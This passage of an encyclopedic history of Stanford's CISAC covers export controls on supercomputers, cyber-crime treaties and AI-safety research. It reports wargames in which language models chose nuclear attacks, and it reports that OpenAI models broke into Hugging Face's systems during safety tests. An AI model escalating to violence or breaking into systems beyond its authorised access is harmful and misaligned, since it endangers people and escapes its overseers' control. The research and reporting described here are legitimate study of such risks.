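GAO's auditors examined the study because the government had repeatedly cited it to justify the new rules. In September 1998, they criticized it mainly because Goodman and his co-authors had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and had not assessed how countries of concern could use such computers for military purposes, although the government had asked them to.

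On the first point, the auditors noted that the study presumed some computers would leak to countries of concern, and called the cost of stopping this intolerable without calculating it. The study was also vague about how many machines are too many to track. The number could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand, and which computers the government could control depends on it. At the Senate hearing on the audit, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, submitted rough sales figures, which the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) reproduces. Companies had sold a few thousand computers of 5,000 to 10,000 MTOPS and some hundreds above 10,000. If 200 machines are too many, even the most powerful group was beyond control, but if the number is several thousand, the government might have been able to track everything above 5,000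 MTOPS.

Senator Thad Cochran noticed a further problem with the definition. If controllability depends on what governments and companies are willing to pay, they can make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to pay anything. Harold Johnson of GAO agreed and said the study should have compared the cost of control with the risk. Reinsch gave one of the missing costs when he complained about the visits. Sending an official abroad for six weeks to check twenty computers would cost $30,000 or $40,000, he said. That is at most $2,000 per computer, which seems tolerable for a supercomputer. Finding out what the machine was doing would have cost far more, because experts would have had to go through its internal data.

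The senators asked Goodman for a written reply and printed it in the hearing record. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, GAO's witnesses had already described the response to their criticisms. Goodman and his co-authors believed that their information and theoretical framework were enough to support the conclusion. They had no figures for how many computers were in use at each level of performance. They were also less sure how precise their definition of "uncontrollable" was, and conceded that they had not fully met its terms. Reinsch added that companies had given them confidential sales data that they could not publish. This may well be true, but it means readers have to take the central finding on trust.

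Reinsch's better argument was that GAO had "asked the wrong question". The auditors had examined foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get an equivalent computer from a non-American maker. They found that American companies dominated the market, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that China, India and Russia could build only a few weaker machines. Reinsch accepted most of this, but his argument was about the thousands of American computers already sold across Europe and Asia, which a Chinese laboratory might buy second-hand. GAO's findings partly support him, because foreign officials told the auditors that they did not enforce American rules on reselling unlicensed computers. But US agencies told the auditors they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an exported machine past the legal limit.

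The second criticism is correct, but the government is mostly to blame. Goodman said that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data, and the study had recommended that it start. Johnson acknowledged at the hearing that only the government could have provided the information. The government then relaxed the rules without that information. When the Energy Department finally examined the nuclear side in June 1998, it concluded that powerful computers would help China most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because China could combine simulations with data from its past explosions. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. The answer to the question the study skipped therefore varied greatly between countries in the same tier.

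Officials also could not explain to GAO why military buyers in tier 3 needed a license for computers starting at 2,000 MTOPS when the study had found that those below 4,000 could not be controlled. They said they had wanted to be conservative. Goodman and his co-authors had themselves made a reasonable case for such a limit in general terms, arguing that it is useful to make an adversary spend more time, money and effort on getting a computer, even if it eventually gets one.

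By the time of the hearing, Goodman and Wolcott had finished a second study with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). It tested the same three premises and found controls on hardware "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, within the reach of a country of concern, and dependent on a computer that governments could still control. The study also discussed judging each computer by the highest performance it could reach, instead of its performance when shipped, as a partial remedy for secret upgrades. Georgia Tech's page for the study calls it "much of the basis" for further changes to the rules in 1999. Goodman later taught there, so this is close to his own account.

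Later progress in computing confirmed the trend the two studies described. In 1998 a good personal computer ran at about 400 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000. Many ordinary office computers then exceeded the level at which a civilian buyer in China had needed a license in 1996, and no government can keep track of office computers. But these figures do not show whether computers of 4,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, when they were still fairly rare.

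### The Cox report

The dispute became more political in 1999, when a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published its report on China's acquisition of American technology. The committee repeated GAO's criticisms of the 1995 study and estimated that China might have received 603 powerful American computers since 1996. It judged that China had been using such computers in its nuclear weapons program, but acknowledged that there was little information about how China used them for military purposes. It also reported that China had bought about 4.5 million smaller computers in 1998, most of them made by Chinese companies, which tends to support Goodman's view of where the market was heading.

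CISAC published an assessment of the Cox report that December, edited by May. In four essays, Panofsky and three other specialists discussed Chinese politics and nuclear doctrine, the alleged theft of weapons designs, scientific exchanges, and missiles. They found the committee's language inflammatory, some of its facts wrong, and several of its conclusions unwarranted. Panofsky thought the committee had overstated the harm to American security. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied with a list of what he said were fifty factual errors in the essays. Because the essays were mainly about other subjects, they did little to answer the committee's criticism of the center's own computer study.

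### A treaty against cyber crime

In the same month, CISAC and the Hoover Institution held a conference at Stanford on international cooperation against cyber crime and terrorism. An attacker can strike a computer abroad from a country where the act is legal or where the police have no duty to help. A few months later, in May 2000, the "I Love You" virus spread around the world from the Philippines, and prosecutors there had to drop the case because the country had no law against what the suspect had done.

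The conference led to a draft treaty, published in August 2000 and known as the Stanford Draft. Goodman wrote it with Abraham Sofaer, a Hoover fellow and former legal adviser to the State Department, and several others, including Cuéllar, the future co-director of CISAC. The treaty would have required member countries to outlaw the same set of attacks on computer systems, including breaking into them, disrupting them and supplying tools for doing so. Members would also have had to prosecute or extradite suspects and help each other collect evidence. The draft exempted government actions taken for public purposes, including military operations. This made agreement easier, but meant that the treaty would have done nothing about attacks by states.

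The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, was already negotiating its own convention. That text also covered computer fraud, child pornography and copyright infringement. The Stanford group left out most offenses that concern content because it wanted a worldwide treaty and countries disagree about what people may publish. It also proposed a permanent international agency to set security standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. The proposed agency was the most original part of the draft. Better standards can stop an attack from an unknown source, while a law against hacking helps only once someone has identified the hacker.

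No government took up the Stanford Draft, and the agency it proposed was never created. The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, came into force in 2004 and now has 84 parties, including the United States and other countries outside Europe. Russia never joined, and in 2017 it proposed a United Nations treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Of its 95 signatories, only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

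The UN convention seeks the worldwide membership that the Stanford group wanted, but its scope is much broader. Human rights organizations and technology companies object that it can apply to almost any crime committed with a computer and lets each government decide how to protect the rights of the people it investigates. The Stanford group's narrow list of offenses would have avoided much of this criticism. But Russia and China probably would not have accepted such a list, since both want international rules to cover content that they consider a threat.

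### The cyber program

CISAC built a larger program on computer security in the 2010s, again with Hoover. Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, helped start a "boot camp" in 2014 that taught congressional staff how cyber attacks work and what policy could do about them. Herbert Lin, a physicist by training, arrived from the National Academies in 2015 and took posts at CISAC and Hoover. In 2019 Zegart and Lin published *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, their edited collection of essays on offensive cyber operations.

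Lin has often warned that spying on a computer and attacking it begin in the same way. The intruder has to find a weakness and get in, and only then chooses whether to copy data or destroy it. A government that discovers foreign software in its networks may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival is gathering information or preparing for war. This is especially dangerous in the systems that control nuclear weapons, where a wrong guess could upset strategic stability. In a 2021 book, Lin argued that modernizing these systems could make them less secure, because every added function makes them more complex and gives an intruder more ways in. He wanted the military to accept fewer functions in return for better security. Sagan's study of nuclear accidents would support similar advice, although Lin is worried about deliberate attacks as well as the mistakes that concerned Sagan.

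FSI opened a separate Cyber Policy Center in 2019 under Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, and Dan Boneh, a computer scientist who works on cryptography. Much of its work has been on social media, elections and the regulation of technology companies. The center has shared people with CISAC, which is also part of FSI. Andrew Grotto, for example, came to Stanford as a CISAC fellow and then ran the Cyber Policy Center's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. But the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose research on online disinformation drew lawsuits and congressional investigations, belonged to the Cyber Policy Center, not CISAC.

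## Artificial intelligence, biosecurity and existential risk

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject at CISAC in 2020, funded mostly by outside donors. That September, Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the center $67,000 to plan projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition". The concern was that a company or country afraid of falling behind competitors might use a system before testing it properly. Sagan had found that the pressure of a crisis can similarly weaken checks.

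A second grant, of $365,361, funded the study of hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, according to Open Philanthropy. Neither announcement names a resulting publication. The most likely one is a 2024 wargame experiment (described below), because the subject fits and Harold Trinkunas, CISAC's deputy director, acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support in it, though he did not say which grant.

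### The Existential Risks Initiative and MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) began on 15 May 2020, a few months before the first grant. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Like CISAC, SERI grew out of a course. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who studies infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a historian and senior research scholar at CISAC, were teaching "Preventing Human Extinction" to undergraduates.

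CISAC houses the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), according to Founders Pledge, which recommended it to donors in about 2021. SERI held conferences, ran reading groups and offered ten-week summer fellowships with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The fellows' projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of how suddenly AI might improve.

By June 2022 SERI had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $185,000 from two smaller funders, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford, and grants and gifts supported his work. Founders Pledge recommended SERI partly on Open Philanthropy's advice and disclosed that it had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the two endorsements are not really independent. It also admitted that any effect on students' careers would be slow and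 hard to measure.

SERI's symposium on 3 April 2026 was about emerging technologies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the opening talk, and later sessions covered AI and geopolitics, weapons of mass destruction, biodefense, energy and public opinion. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists eighteen speakers, but only Sagan and Rose Gottemoeller, a former arms control negotiator, with a CISAC affiliation. CISAC mainly contributed by bringing people together.

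SERI probably had its largest effect on AI research through the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS). AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. In the first program, students worked on alignment for two months under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for it in November 2021, $1,008,127 for the next group, beginning in April 2022, and $2,047,268 for a third. By then the program had added seminars and workshops and introduced its students to alignment researchers in Berkeley.

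The three rounds came to about $3.25 million, more than seven times the two grants to CISAC. Open Philanthropy paid all of it to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity separate from Stanford that supports university research groups. MATS therefore had its funding, and much of its professional network, outside Stanford from early on, which must have made it easier to leave. It was still advertising jobs as SERI MATS in May 2023, but later dropped the Stanford initiative's name and became an independent organization.

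### Language models in simulated crises

In 2023 the US Defense Department was trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for military planning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how such models would run a country's foreign policy without human supervision. None of the six researchers listed CISAC as an affiliation, but the center and SERI partly funded one of them, Max Lamparth. Kochenderfer, who had no post at CISAC at the time, reviewed the work. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

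Each simulation had eight imaginary countries, loosely based on real ones, and the same model made the decisions for all eight. The simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn the model wrote its private reasoning for each country, then chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. There were three starting scenarios, in which the world was neutral, an invasion had taken place, or a cyberattack had taken place. Five models were each run ten times on every scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

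Rivera and colleagues gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing and 28 for non-nuclear violence to 60 for a nuclear attack. They then averaged the daily totals across countries. These are the results for the neutral start:

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions per simulation | Nuclear actions per simulation | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
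| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 base model | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The base model is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once produced "We have it! Let's use it." as its justification for a nuclear attack. Companies do not normally sell models in this state, but Rivera and colleagues included it because people can sometimes undo the safety training.

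The counts of violent actions are more informative than the escalation score. Fifteen acts of posturing add as much to the score as one nuclear attack, so GPT-3.5 scored higher than the base model even though the base model took 17 times as many nuclear actions. Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons but had the lowest score. The evidence that crises grew worse over time is fairly weak. The average score rose from start to end for every model and scenario, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. The evidence of an arms race is clearer, since every model kept building up its countries' forces.

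The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. This study can more fairly be called CISAC's own, because three of its six authors listed the center as an affiliation: Lamparth, Trinkunas and Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies China's military.

In a wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where a US aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. In the first move, each team set the rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with one model writing the whole discussion for a team of six. Each model played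 80 games in each version of the setup.

Across the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5 was the closest to human behavior by this count, which gives every action equal weight, but it was also the most likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. It did so more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, the first of which was to protect American lives. In the first move, however, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

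The simulated discussions were a clearer failure. Players made short statements and almost always agreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to what the team did. Such a model would therefore be almost useless for predicting how a particular group of leaders would behave.

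These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced all the models in both experiments. Results from newer models conflict. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the strategist Kenneth Payne found newer models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulations. League and Dawson, who work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, got a different result in a small test of their own. Two simulated nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the game gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

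League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Others blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about coercion than about calming a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, but goals could also explain the escalation in their study. Even in their "neutral" scenario, one country wanted to recover its historic borders by all available means, and the team acknowledged that it had not tested enough without conflicting goals.

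League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so their test cannot establish which explanation is correct. They propose a few hundred runs with the same model and scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. This would be inexpensive and well worth doing. Even finding that goals are the cause would be only partly reassuring, because a government asking an AI system for advice in a crisis would certainly state its goals.

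### AI and nuclear deterrence

Governments are more likely to use AI for warning and surveillance than to let it run their foreign policy. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on emerging technologies, argue that such uses could weaken strategic stability. AI could combine data from many sensors to find mobile missiles and submarines, which precise conventional weapons might then destroy. A country that feared such an attack would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons early. AI could also shorten the time for decisions, and leaders in a hurry rely more on mental shortcuts. The Stanton Foundation, not Open Philanthropy, funded this project.

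In the same collection, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that the danger depends on how confident a country is that its forces could survive an attack. A government that lacks this confidence may automate the checking of warnings to save time instead of waiting for people to do it. If so, better surveillance both threatens a rival's forces and pushes the rival toward hasty automation. Warning systems are poorly suited to automation because no one has a large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train them. Developers would have to use simulations, and the dispute over wargames shows how strongly a simulation's design can affect the result.

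Horowitz also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Armed forces want equipment that works and test it strictly, and their leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that any government would let a machine decide to launch, but they are less convincing about accidents in general. The units Sagan studied also wanted to avoid accidents, yet they hid mistakes and repeated them.

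Trinkunas and Lin recommend keeping people and simple, separate equipment in the warning system. They also suggest that the United States could rely on submarines and bombers instead of fixed missiles, which it might feel it had to launch before a suspected attack arrived. This proposal's weakness is that it depends on submarines staying hidden, which AI may make harder. Trinkunas and Lin mention ways to hide from sensors or deceive them, but nobody yet knows whether AI will help more with hiding submarines or finding them.

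Fearon is studying the same question, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute, and his best-known theory suggests one reason it is difficult. He argued in 1995 that rivals may fight because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. A country can display a missile at a parade, but it can hardly prove how good its software is without helping the other side defeat it.

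### Biological threats

CISAC's interest in biological weapons dates from its original course, in which the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg lectured on them. The methods of nuclear arms control are poorly suited to this field. Inspectors can count missiles, but a laboratory that studies a pathogen to make a vaccine needs much the same skills and equipment as one that develops weapons. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no system of inspections.

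Relman, the former science co-director, built up the center's work on biosecurity. In 2006 he co-chaired a National Academies committee that urged the government to look beyond a fixed list of dangerous germs, because advances in biology would keep creating threats that were not on it. In 2024 he and 37 other scientists warned against making "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognize such organisms. No one had yet made them, and the group asked scientists not to do so unless new evidence showed that they would be safe.

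AI could make Relman's older concern more serious by helping people design organisms or do work that used to need an expert. So far, CISAC has mostly hosted discussions of this rather than published experiments on it. The 2026 symposium had two sessions on biodefense, and all four speakers came from outside the center. Kochenderfer has named biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas where AI's rapid progress is forcing people to deal with safety, so the subject may get more attention under him.

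### Lessons from aviation and the testing of AI

Kochenderfer worries most that people will rely on AI before anyone has properly checked that it works. In a November 2026 interview with CISAC, he said aviation and nuclear technology offer useful lessons because in both fields countries have cooperated, agreed on standards and exchanged safety information. He also said he wants to find out what AI will require people to do differently.

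His own collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, shows why the aviation model is attractive. Its designers described mathematically how two aircraft might move during an encounter. A computer worked out in advance the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. Engineers could simulate millions of encounters before a pilot used the system, and count how often it prevented a collision or caused one.

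A general-purpose AI model is much harder to check than an aircraft. Nobody can list all the situations it will meet, and its developer may replace it within months, while an aircraft can stay in service for decades. The incentives to share safety information also differ. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, so competitors gain from sharing what they learn. An AI company that reports a dangerous failure may give away how its model works or teach others to misuse it. Military uses may also limit sharing. Countries have shared far more about the safety of nuclear power reactors than about accidents with nuclear weapons, and AI has both civilian and military uses, often in the same model.

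Safety testing can itself be dangerous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety tests in July 2026. It also found that the speed of AI development and the cost of computing were straining the researchers who run such tests.

Zegart and Kahl discussed the break-in on an FSI podcast in October 2026. Their subjects included why the most advanced models need independent testing and what the break-in showed about the concentration of power in a few companies (Morgan, 2026, *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*). Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving outside evaluators more work, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. An evaluator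 who needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to avoid displeasing the company. CISAC's 1995 computer study had a related weakness because it relied on confidential sales data. Independent testing will convince outsiders only if the testers can publish what they find, including results the company would prefer to keep private.

### Work that belongs to other parts of Stanford

CISAC's scholars hold several posts, so the center can easily get credit for other institutions' work. In August 2026 Kochenderfer and Zegart won $100,000 to design AI agents that search satellite images, photographs and documents in several languages for signs of secret nuclear programs. They also plan a standard test of how reliably the agents do this. The project fits CISAC's history well, since the agents are meant to help with searches like the one for the North Korean site that Hecker could not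 find. But the money came from HAI and the Hoover Institution's Technology Policy Accelerator, according to Stanford HAI's *New Stanford Grants Tackle AI's Impact on Global Security and Geopolitics* (2026). The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, a guide to new technologies that Lin edits, also belongs to the accelerator, which Zegart leads.

The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance is harder to assign to one center. Grotto ran it at the Cyber Policy Center, but FSI's announcement of Fearon's appointment in September 2026 lists it as a CISAC program. Its field includes AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies for models, chips or data centers. Another of the August grants is directly relevant to AI sovereignty. Jennifer Pan, a professor of communication, and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo will use past US–China trade cases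 to test whether AI agents built on American and Chinese models give officials different information. That project, too, belongs to HAI and Hoover.
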